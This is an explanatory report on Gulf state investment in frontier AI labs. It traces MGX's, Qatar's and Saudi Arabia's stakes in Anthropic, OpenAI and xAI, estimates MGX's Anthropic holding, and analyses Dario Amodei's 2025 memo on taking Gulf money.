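# Gulf state investment in frontier AI labs: what it buys and how its influence can be limited

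## Who the Gulf state investors are and why AI labs want their money

Investors owned or controlled by the governments of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman have bought shares in the frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Elon Musk's xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Some of the investors are sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Others are companies with a narrower purpose, such as MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up to invest in AI.

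The practice is controversial because the money is plentiful and the governments behind it are autocratic. In a 2025 memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weighed the benefits of Gulf capital against the harm of enriching "dictators". By November 2026 Anthropic's shares were trading on the Nasdaq, and *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) put MGX's unrealized gain on its stake at about $20 billion. An investor can own shares in a company without holding votes, having access to its information or technology, or changing what it does, but arguments about such deals often conflate these four things.

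### Shares, funding rounds and control

A private company (one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange) raises money by creating new shares and selling them to investors it has picked. Each sale is called a funding round, and rounds are usually lettered in order, such as Series G and then Series H. One or more lead investors negotiate the share price, and the other investors pay the same price. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. It is extrapolated from the sale of a small part of the company, not from an offer to buy all of it.

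Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). If that valuation includes the new cash, as stated valuations usually do, all the investors in the round together received 6.7% of the company, and one who put in $1 billion received about 0.1%. The new shares also diluted existing holdings, so a shareholder who had 1% before the round and bought nothing in it had about 0.93% afterwards. Early investors therefore often negotiate a pro rata right, which lets them buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage.

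Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, so whoever can elect most of the board controls the company. In the simplest case, each share carries one vote. But a company can also issue shares with ten votes or none, so an investor's share of the votes can differ from its share of the company's value.

Even with one vote per share, a large stake may carry no control. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) holds such a stake in Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company that bought into xAI in 2024. Kingdom Holding Company's *Integrated Annual Report 2025* shows that at the end of that year the company's founder, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, owned 78.1%, PIF owned 16.9%, and other shareholders owned 5.0%. About 17 cents of every dollar Kingdom Holding makes on xAI therefore belong indirectly to the Saudi state. But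 the state cannot outvote the prince, so by ownership Kingdom Holding is a private investor with a state minority shareholder.

It is harder to say how freely Prince Alwaleed can act. The Saudi authorities detained him in an earlier crackdown, and he struggled afterwards to recover his political and financial standing in the kingdom, according to Trends MENA's *Al-Waleed to sell 16.87 percent of his firm to Saudi sovereign fund*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the fund that bought those shares. Alwaleed may therefore depend on the crown prince in ways that a shareholder register doesn't show.

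### The investors and who directs them

Abu Dhabi is the largest and richest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and three of its institutions matter most here. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund of about $385 billion. According to Circuit's *L'Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*, an Abu Dhabi government body called the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs oversees Mubadala, the emirate's other main funds and the state oil company. G42 is an AI and cloud computing company founded in 2018. Mubadala took a stake in it in 2020, and the American investment firm Silver Lake also owns a stake, according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX* (2024).

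MGX is the third and youngest of these investors, and it joins the labs' funding rounds most often. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, had established in January 2024, formally created it. The founding announcement, G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, names Mubadala and G42 as partners and lists three fields of investment: semiconductors, AI infrastructure such as data centers, and AI models and applications.

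The council's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also became chairman of MGX. The first board also included Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive; Jassem Al Zaabi, who heads Abu Dhabi's finance department; Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42; and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who left a senior post at Mubadala to run MGX. Every member was an official or an executive of a company in which the state held shares. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) describes a board meeting that Tahnoon chaired in October 2026, when the same group was still in place.

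MGX's money no longer comes only from Abu Dhabi. MGX closed its first fund at $49 billion on July 1, 2026, above its $45 billion target, and the fund had already invested in 14 companies by then, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and other large institutions contributed. These investors are based in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to an MGX press release cited in PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*. Sergie (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's ADGM now holds more than $100B in AI money*, ranks MGX as the largest AI vehicle in Abu Dhabi's financial center.

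Dina concludes that MGX now looks less like a Gulf sovereign fund and more like a global asset manager. This is a fair description of where its money comes from, but not necessarily of who controls it. In an ordinary investment fund, contributors provide the money, and the manager chooses the investments and casts the votes that come with them. If MGX's fund works this way, a foreign pension fund's contribution lets a state-controlled manager invest more than the state itself put in, without reducing Abu Dhabi's control over the shares MGX buys.

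Saudi Arabia invests through PIF and through Humain, an AI company that PIF backs, so both ultimately answer to the crown prince. Hancock reports that Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI's merger with SpaceX. The Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority, both sovereign wealth funds, joined Kingdom Holding in an xAI funding round in December 2024.

### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

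Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president and has been national security adviser since 2016 and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since March 2023, according to The National's *Profile* (2023). He also chairs MGX, G42 and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the country's largest sovereign wealth fund, according to the government's Abu Dhabi Media Office.

| Offices of state | Companies and funds in the chair |
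|---|---|
| National security adviser of the UAE | MGX, which buys shares in AI labs |
| Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | G42, which builds AI systems and data centers |
| Chair of the AI council that created MGX | Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, with about $1 trillion |

Because the UAE's national security adviser also chairs MGX, it is hard to tell the fund's commercial decisions from political ones. A government that wants a fund to act for reasons of state usually has to instruct its managers, which leaves traces such as a letter or an objection. At MGX, no such instruction is needed. As security adviser, the chairman also knows whatever he has learned about a lab through MGX. A contract can forbid MGX to pass on a document, but he will still know what he read in it.

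Tahnoon acted in both roles in G42's dealings with Washington, as chairman of the company under scrutiny and as the security official of a partner government. American officials worried about G42's Chinese equipment and its business with Chinese technology firms. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarized in Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, a CIA officer examined G42 and advised Tahnoon over several months on what had to change. G42 removed Chinese technology from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company.

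A second episode from the same reporting is more contested. Shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company with links to Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. That May, the administration pledged the UAE about 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, roughly a fifth of them for G42. The White House denied any conflict of interest. The timing is documented, but the reporting doesn't show that one deal was made in exchange for the other.

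None of this proves that MGX buys shares on behalf of the security services. It has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which compete with one another, and this looks much like an investor spreading its bets. A government that wanted a foothold in whichever lab came out ahead would do the same. Tahnoon's portfolio can also change. In early 2026 Abu Dhabi moved ADQ, a $263 billion fund that Tahnoon had chaired, into a new vehicle under the emirate's crown prince, as Semafor reported in *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle*. The ruling family appoints the chairmen of these funds and can replace them, so a lab that trusts a particular chairman is in effect trusting the family.

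### Political systems and surveillance

Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100, classes all three main investing states as "Not Free." In its country reports, the UAE scores 18, Saudi Arabia 9 and Qatar 25. The UAE bans political parties, and its seven hereditary rulers hold final executive, legislative and judicial authority. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy whose citizens elect no national officials and whose government relies on pervasive surveillance and on criminal penalties for dissent. In Qatar the emir holds all executive and legislative power, and most residents are noncitizens without political rights.

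The UAE's human rights record deserves the closest look because Abu Dhabi is the most active of these investors in the labs. In 2025, an Emirati court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial that Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) calls unfair. Amnesty International's *United Arab Emirates* also reports cases of enforced disappearance and arbitrary detention. Electronic surveillance has been part of this repression for a decade. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2017) reports that the government used expensive surveillance software against a leading human rights activist in 2016. More recently, IFEX, a network of free-expression organizations, republished a rights group's warning about wide facial-recognition networks, spyware and harsh cybercrime laws.

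In December 2019, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using the popular messaging app ToTok to track its users' conversations and movements, citing American officials who knew of a classified assessment. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The Associated Press used company records to link ToTok to G42, while a ToTok co-founder denied that the app was a spying tool. G42 has changed a good deal since then, but the case gives critics a specific reason to care that its chairman also chairs a shareholder in three AI labs.

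### Why the labs want the money

Training and running frontier models takes chips and data centers, and a lab has to commit to much of this computing capacity before the resulting models bring in any revenue. The sums are unusually large even for the technology industry. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion into AI infrastructure in the United States, with MGX as a founding partner. Anthropic earmarked its $65 billion funding round of May 2026 for more computing capacity.

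AI companies raised $416.6 billion between January and July 1, 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, and most of it went to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March round alone. For comparison, the data firm Crunchbase counted $300 billion of investment in about 6,000 startups worldwide in the first quarter of 2026.

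The Gulf funds are among the few investors that can contribute billions to one funding round and then invest again in the next. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and OpenAI's round in March, which was at least its fifth investment in OpenAI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research center, argues that the Gulf's "appetite for scale and speed" makes it an outside accelerator for American AI.

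The labs could survive without Gulf money. MGX's entire first fund is smaller than Anthropic's May round. Labs can also now raise money on the stock market. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised about $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Al Bayan, and Anthropic's listing followed in November. Gulf money probably mattered most to the labs before these listings, when they depended on a small number of private investors.

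### What the investors want

The investors say they want returns, an economy that can do without oil, and a place in the AI industry. MGX marketed its fund to investors as exposure to AI through "differentiated and restricted opportunities." At the October 2026 meeting, its directors discussed using some existing holdings to provide cash to early-stage investors, a routine concern for fund managers. Financial analysts had criticized PIF and Mubadala for investing in 2017 in SoftBank's Vision Fund, which lost heavily on the office company WeWork. The gain on Anthropic weakens that criticism somewhat.

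The economic aim is just as explicit. Hancock reports that the UAE wants AI to contribute 40% of its gross domestic product by 2031 and Saudi Arabia wants 12% by the end of the decade. Kingdom Holding Company's (2026) announcement about a deal with PIF describes the fund's strategy as maximizing returns and redeploying the capital at home. Tahnoon introduced MGX as a "national champion" that would advance AI "for the benefit of humanity," and by late 2025 he was praising its progress in building "intelligence hubs" in the UAE, the United States and Europe, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025).

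Critics see a political purpose in the same activity. Human Rights Watch describes a long-term Emirati strategy to improve the country's reputation abroad while preventing scrutiny of its abuses. Its examples are global and popular events, but extending the argument to AI shares is a small step, because a government that co-leads a famous company's funding round also gains respectability. Others worry more about technology and leverage, because the shareholdings bring a surveillance state closer to the people who build the most capable AI systems and to the government that licenses chip exports.

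Both accounts can be true, since a holding can make money and raise the investor's standing at the same time. But an investor who wants only returns needs shares that rise in price and the freedom to sell them, while a government that wants a place in the industry also needs chips and domestic data centers. Abu Dhabi is getting these too. G42 is building a campus of up to 5 gigawatts there, with OpenAI among its partners, and the first Nvidia chips for it arrived in May 2026.

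## Finding out what each state investor owns

Gulf investors rarely disclose how many shares they hold in a frontier lab or how much they paid. Researchers have to piece the holdings together from funding announcements, press reports and, since SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026, securities filings. These records usually include the date, the size of the round and the investors' names, but seldom how much each one invested. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI is one of the few Gulf purchases with a published price.

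### The purchases on record

The table covers purchases whose dates and Gulf buyers are public. A participant is an investor that joined a round without leading it.

| Lab | Date | Size of round | Valuation | Gulf investors | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | MGX | Participant |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $6.6 billion of existing shares | $500 billion | MGX | Participant |
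| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX | Co-lead |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion (Series C) | About $50 billion | Kingdom Holding, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority, MGX | Participants |
| xAI | Early 2026 | $20 billion (Series E) | About $230 billion | Humain ($3 billion), MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Participants |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority | Participant |
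| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Co-lead (MGX), participant (Qatar Investment Authority) |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX | Participant |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $93.5 billion (stock market listing) | About $1.5 trillion | MGX | Buyer in the public offering |

The large 2026 valuations include the money raised in each round. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so the round's investors together received 14.3% of the company (122 divided by 852). Before the new money, OpenAI was valued at $730 billion and Anthropic, in May, at $900 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

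MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, within a year of its creation. A year later it joined a group that bought OpenAI shares from current and former employees. Because these were existing shares, the purchase raised MGX's stake without bringing OpenAI any cash. Varghese describes the March 2026 purchase as MGX's fifth follow-on investment (a further purchase by an existing shareholder) in OpenAI. MGX has therefore apparently bought shares six times, and the table lists only three of those purchases. The others may include installments of larger rounds, such as the $40 billion round in 2025 led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank.

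A stock market listing would force OpenAI to publish a list of its largest shareholders. PitchBook (2026), a data firm that tracks private companies, reports that OpenAI has confidentially filed an S-1, the registration document that a company submits to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it sells shares to the public. The SEC reviews a confidential draft before anyone else can read it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first major AI lab to go public. OpenAI was still preparing for a possible listing in October 2026, so in late November its shares had no daily market price and outsiders had no official list of who owned them.

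### xAI and the conversion into SpaceX shares

More Gulf states have invested in xAI than in either of its rivals. Hancock calls Kingdom Holding and the Omani and Qatari funds "foundational investors" in the Series C of December 2024, and xAI's own list of investors also included MGX. These four and about a dozen other investors together bought only about 12% of xAI in that round, so their holdings from it were smaller than "foundational" suggests.

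Humain's holding is easier to work out because the amount it invested is public. It put $3 billion into a round that reportedly valued xAI at about $230 billion, so it received about 1.3%. Humain said the deal made it a "significant" minority shareholder.

SpaceX then took over xAI in February 2026, and Humain's holding became SpaceX shares. The reported terms valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company, and Humain's 1.3% of xAI became about 0.26% of SpaceX. New shares sold in SpaceX's June listing diluted this to about 0.25%. At the $1.77 trillion valuation that Hancock reported just before the listing, the holding would be worth about $4.4 billion.

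Humain has probably made money, but its stake in an AI lab has become a small stake in a company whose value at the merger came mostly from rockets and satellites. It can't sell its interest in the AI business separately.

The merger also turned earlier SpaceX shareholders into part owners of xAI. Two Abu Dhabi conglomerates, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, invested in SpaceX in 2022, before xAI existed, so a search of xAI's funding rounds would miss them. Sheikh Tahnoon has chaired International Holding Company, but both conglomerates are listed companies with private shareholders. Whether they count as state investors depends on how one classes the ruling family's business interests.

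### Anthropic before and after its listing

The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and Anthropic named it among the significant investors in the $30 billion round of February 2026. MGX already held Anthropic shares when it co-led the February round, according to Varghese. Abu Dhabi's connection to Anthropic goes back to 2024, when a Mubadala company bought shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

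In November 2026 Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg reported that MGX bought more shares in this offering. MGX bought the same class of shares as the public, and nothing indicates that it paid a different price. Anthropic also privately sold $26 billion of shares without ordinary votes, also at $83 each, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. No Gulf investor took part in that private sale.

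Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) concluded in June that the UAE had more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state. Known investments support this, at least by number of labs. The UAE's MGX holds shares in all three labs and has bought repeatedly. Qatar has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's only known exposure is to xAI.

### What "co-led" says about the amount paid

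MGX co-led two of the largest funding rounds in history, but that doesn't establish that it is a dominant shareholder. The title of co-lead has no legal definition. A lead investor negotiates the price and usually commits more money than most other participants. When a company names several co-leads, they may have paid very different amounts, and the company may award the title partly to reward loyalty or attract other investors. The title does show that the lab was willing to associate itself publicly with MGX.

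The title is a poor guide to how much an investor contributed, as OpenAI's March 2026 round shows. OpenAI had announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would supply $110 billion. That left about $12 billion of the final $122 billion for MGX and all the other investors. Even the whole $12 billion would have bought only 1.4% of OpenAI, and MGX probably bought much less, since several other firms shared that amount.

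Anthropic's May 2026 round had seven co-leads, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the website anintent: Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital, Capital Group, Coatue and D1 Capital Partners. MGX took part but was not a co-lead. An equal split of the whole $65 billion among the seven would be $9.3 billion each, but other investors also contributed, so the co-leads' actual average was lower. The May round was more than twice as large as February's, so MGX may have paid more as an ordinary participant in May than as a co-lead in February. Ranking investors by title could therefore easily put them in the wrong order.

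### Estimating MGX's stake in Anthropic

A better clue to MGX's holding came with the listing. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the November 19 closing price of $97.17. An unrealized gain is the difference between what an investor's shares are worth and what it paid for them, before it sells any. The number of shares follows from it:

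*number of shares = gain ÷ (market price − average price paid)*

MGX did not disclose the average price it paid per share. If it had paid nothing, all $97.17 per share would be profit, and a $20 billion gain would require about 206 million shares. MGX did pay something, so its profit per share is smaller and it must own more shares than that, provided that the reported gain is accurate and covers the entire holding.

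Calculating an investor's percentage stake requires the total number of Anthropic shares, and published valuations are a poor guide to that number. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. If that were the total, 206 million shares would be 1.1% of the company. But many of those 18 billion shares do not exist yet. The figure is a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares Anthropic would have to issue if employees used all their stock options and lenders converted their loans into stock.

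The prospectus, which describes the shares to buyers, has a lower figure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) quotes 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering, based on the preliminary terms. That excludes about 2.85 billion shares that employees could receive through options and stock awards. Anthropic later sold 302 million more new shares than those terms assumed, bringing the total to about 13.4 billion. If the preliminary figure also left out the shares in the $26 billion private sale, the total is about 13.7 billion. With 13.5 billion as a middle figure, MGX's minimum stake is 1.5% of existing shares.

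The same confusion affected the company's reported value. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in coverage of a single price range, each supported by the filing but based on a different share count. Neither count is wrong. The outstanding shares show what MGX owns now, while the diluted count shows roughly what its percentage would be if everyone with a right to new shares used it.

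The price MGX paid per share can be estimated from Anthropic's valuations and share count. Anthropic created about 1.3 billion shares in the listing and the private sale, excluding the underwriters' extra allotment. Subtracting these from the 18 billion leaves about 16.7 billion diluted shares beforehand, so the May valuation of $965 billion was roughly $57 a share. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion just after the February round to $900 billion just before the May round. If the share count stayed about the same in between, the February price was about $24. The same method gives about $13 for September 2025. If Anthropic awarded employees new stock between rounds, the true earlier prices would be somewhat higher.

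For purchases before that, the loans Amazon made in 2023 and 2024 offer a rough price comparison. They convert into stock at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). An investor who bought ordinary shares in those years may have paid more, since lenders often negotiate a favorable conversion price.

| Average price paid | Shares held | Total cost | Share of 13.5 billion outstanding | Share of 18 billion diluted |
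|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 206 million | $0 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| $13 | 238 million | $3.1 billion | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| $24 | 273 million | $6.6 billion | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| $40 | 350 million | $14.0 billion | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| $57 | 498 million | $28.4 billion | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The total cost helps to rule out the higher average prices. An average of $57 would mean MGX had spent $28.4 billion on Anthropic, more than half the size of its $49 billion fund, which had already invested in 14 companies by July. It would also mean the cheap shares MGX bought before May hardly lowered the average. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying across several rounds had kept the firm's average entry valuation attractive, which fits an average well below the May price. A reasonable central estimate is therefore a stake of about 2% of the outstanding shares, with 1.5% as the minimum and anything above 3% unlikely.

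Such a stake is large for a financial investor but small compared with those of Anthropic's cloud partners. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) valued the holdings of these two American venture capital firms at the end of the first trading week. MGX's shares would have been worth about $24 billion then if it had paid an average of $24 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, so each holds roughly seven times as much as MGX.

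The estimate is weakest for MGX's most recent purchases. If MGX had bought 101 million shares early on at $5 each, then spent $3 billion in February, $2 billion in May and $1 billion in the listing, it would own 273 million shares with a total gain of $20 billion. The last two purchases would account for nearly half of its spending but only 8% of the gain, because those shares had little time to rise. MGX could have spent another $5 billion in the listing and added only about $0.9 billion to its gain, which is too little to detect in a figure of "about $20 billion".

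Anthropic's shares fell $8.26 the next day to close at $88.91, which cut MGX's paper profit by at least $1.7 billion. MGX still held the same number of shares, so anyone repeating the calculation needs the share price from the day the gain refers to.

### What can distort the picture

Abu Dhabi may hold Anthropic shares outside MGX. Investors often buy through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold a single investment, and its name may not identify the owner. Mubadala bought FTX's Anthropic shares through a company called ATIC Third International Investment Company. If Mubadala has since transferred those shares to MGX, they may account for part of the $20 billion gain. If it has kept them, Abu Dhabi's total stake is larger than MGX's. Adding the two holdings without knowing which is true could count the same shares twice.

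Outside money, by contrast, lowers the estimate, because any part of the Anthropic stake held by MGX's fund belongs partly to the fund's outside investors. If outsiders supplied 40% of the money behind a 2% stake, the Gulf state's economic stake would be 1.2%, before fees. MGX could still control the votes of the whole 2%, so a single percentage can't describe both the state's economic stake and MGX's voting power.

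An investor's percentage can also change while the investor does nothing. Amazon has converted only some of its loans into stock, and Technopolis News reports that converting the rest would raise its stake from 14.7% to 23.8%. That would require about 1.6 billion new shares and would reduce another investor's 2% holding to about 1.8%. The listing caused smaller changes within days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) took its percentages from the preliminary filing, but Google's stake had fallen from 13.7% to 13.4% by the final prospectus. One reason is that Google had agreed to spend a fixed $10 billion, which bought fewer shares at $83 than at the $74 the preliminary filing assumed.

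A funding announcement shows who bought shares on a certain date, but later sales can make that record worthless, because an investor can sell its shares privately without a new announcement. A public offering is more transparent about sales. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic promises to identify the shareholders who sell in the offering. They sold about 23.6 million shares, a small fraction of the total. Shareholders who kept their shares did not have to be listed.

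US rules do require a company to name, elsewhere in the prospectus, anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary votes, which leaves Anthropic with at most about 9.7 billion voting shares. A Gulf fund could still own $40 billion worth of them at the first day's closing price and stay below 5%. Every estimate of MGX's holding at an average price of $40 or less is also below 5%, so Anthropic need not have named MGX.

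After a listing, the same threshold applies, but the investor must do the reporting, by filing a public notice when it goes above 5% of a listed class of voting shares. Large investment managers under US jurisdiction must also report their listed American shares every quarter, whatever percentage they hold. Mubadala and PIF have filed such reports. The first ones to cover Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027, and if one includes MGX's shares, under its own name or a parent's, an exact number can replace the estimate. The reports don't include purchase prices or the identity of a fund's outside investors. They also don't cover private companies, so they won't show MGX's stake in OpenAI until OpenAI lists.

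## Deciding whether to take the money: Anthropic's 2025 memo

Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic before Anthropic asked any Gulf government for money. In 2024 one of the emirate's companies bought shares in Anthropic from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, in a sale that Anthropic did not run but could influence. Anthropic's founders reportedly rejected Saudi Arabia as a buyer but accepted Abu Dhabi. Sixteen months later Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment itself. His message, which leaked within days, is the most detailed explanation known of a frontier lab's reasoning about taking such money.

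### The FTX share sale

FTX and its sister company Alameda had paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic in 2021. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares to repay customers. Anthropic's executives ruled out Saudi buyers, according to CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), and one source said they cited national security. Amodei and his sister Daniela, both founders, had the right to challenge any buyer, but they took no part in the talks and did not plan to challenge Mubadala. CNBC's account relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

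Court filings give firmer evidence of who bought. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which Mubadala wholly owns, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). It agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, or $30 each. The sale valued Anthropic at $18.4 billion, so ATIC received about 2.7% of the company. (The $30 is not comparable with the $83 of the 2026 listing. It implies about 613 million shares in 2024, against the roughly 18 billion implied by the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation. Funding rounds alone can't explain that increase, so Anthropic must have split its shares.)

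FTX sold its Anthropic shares in two sales, and ATIC bought about 37% of the total. In the first, FTX sold 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers, and ATIC took 56% of them, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. FTX sold the remaining 15 million at the same price a little over two months later, as the cryptocurrency site Bitcoinist reported. The technology magazine WIRED later wrote that ATIC had bought the majority of FTX's shares, which is true only of the first sale. Damac, a private property group in Dubai, also bought about $50 million of FTX's shares in July 2024, according to Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026).

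CNBC reported that the shares Abu Dhabi bought carried no voting rights. Anthropic received no cash from the sale because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. It gave up little by refusing the Saudis, since other buyers were willing to pay the same price.

It is unclear why national security ruled out Saudi Arabia but not Abu Dhabi. CNBC suggested that Anthropic might be worried about technology with both civilian and military uses, and noted that Saudi Arabia was growing closer to China. But American officials had the same worry about Abu Dhabi, and G42 was only just resolving their concerns about its Chinese equipment in March 2024. The shares' lack of voting rights doesn't explain the difference either, because it would also have applied to a Saudi buyer. Perhaps the founders trusted Washington's work with G42, or thought a Saudi shareholder would be more embarrassing after the 2018 killing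 of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

### What Amodei told staff

According to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025), Amodei sent the message on July 20, 2025, over Slack, Anthropic's internal chat system. WIRED obtained it and published long extracts. Anthropic planned to approach investors in the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei's case for taking the money began with scale. He put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that without this money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier." Anthropic was founded on the bet that AI will turn out safer if developers who worry about its dangers are among the leaders, so falling behind would mean losing its influence over how others build the technology, as well as losing business. Anyone who rejects that bet has much less reason to accept the rest of the argument.

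Amodei then distinguished between accepting Gulf investment and building data centers in the Gulf. Anthropic had opposed large data centers there because it considered it dangerous to hand authoritarian governments the AI supply chain, meaning the chips and the buildings that house them. Those governments could use it to gain military power or leverage over democracies. A "purely financial" investment would not hand over chips or data centers. A government that hosts a data center controls its electricity, its staff's visas and which police can enter it, and may be able to copy a model stored there. Owning shares does not by itself give an investor any of these powers.

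But the two are less separate than "purely financial" suggests. Profits from Anthropic shares can pay for chips, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. The phrase also describes the deal only when it is signed, and Amodei conceded that the relationship might not stay that way. He wrote that investors who might contribute to future rounds would have "some soft power", which would make later requests harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not be able to raise the largest sums unless it agreed to more than a sale of shares.

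Amodei planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions, which he expected to be many billions, and to "hold firm" if investors asked for more. In the published extracts, he sets no limit on the total to back up this negotiating plan, names no one outside management who would have to approve an exception, and gives staff no way to learn that an investor had asked for one.

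A passage headed "Erosion of Standards" explained why Anthropic's position had changed. The company had lobbied against big Gulf data centers because it feared a race to the bottom, in which AI companies would gain an advantage by forming ever closer ties with the region and no central authority would stop them. The lobbying failed. By July 2025 the Trump administration had made its chip pledge to the UAE, and Amodei believed most rivals were now comfortable running their largest training projects in the Gulf. He wanted to make up some of Anthropic's resulting disadvantage in a less objectionable way.

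Amodei acknowledged that the decision would enrich "dictators" and called this a real downside, but he thought "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on." He also predicted accusations of hypocrisy and scorned the people who would make them. In his view, a company can consistently argue that nobody should be allowed to do something and then reluctantly do it once the ban has failed and everyone else is doing it.

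### The race to the bottom as a choice between two labs

A small model shows when that position is consistent. Suppose two labs, A and B, would both prefer that neither took Gulf money. If only one takes it, that lab gains a competitive edge worth 2 points and the other loses 2. If both take it, the edges cancel out. Each acceptance also does some harm by enriching autocrats and bringing them closer to the technology. Both labs care about this harm, so each loses 1 point for every acceptance, including the other lab's. The numbers are only illustrative.

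| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +1 |
| **A accepts** | A: +1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by accepting whether B refuses (+1 instead of 0) or accepts (−2 instead of −3). B faces the same choice, so both accept and end up with −2, though both would have had 0 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A ban that binds both labs moves them to the top left cell, so Amodei is right that there is no contradiction in sincerely campaigning for the ban and accepting the money if the campaign fails.

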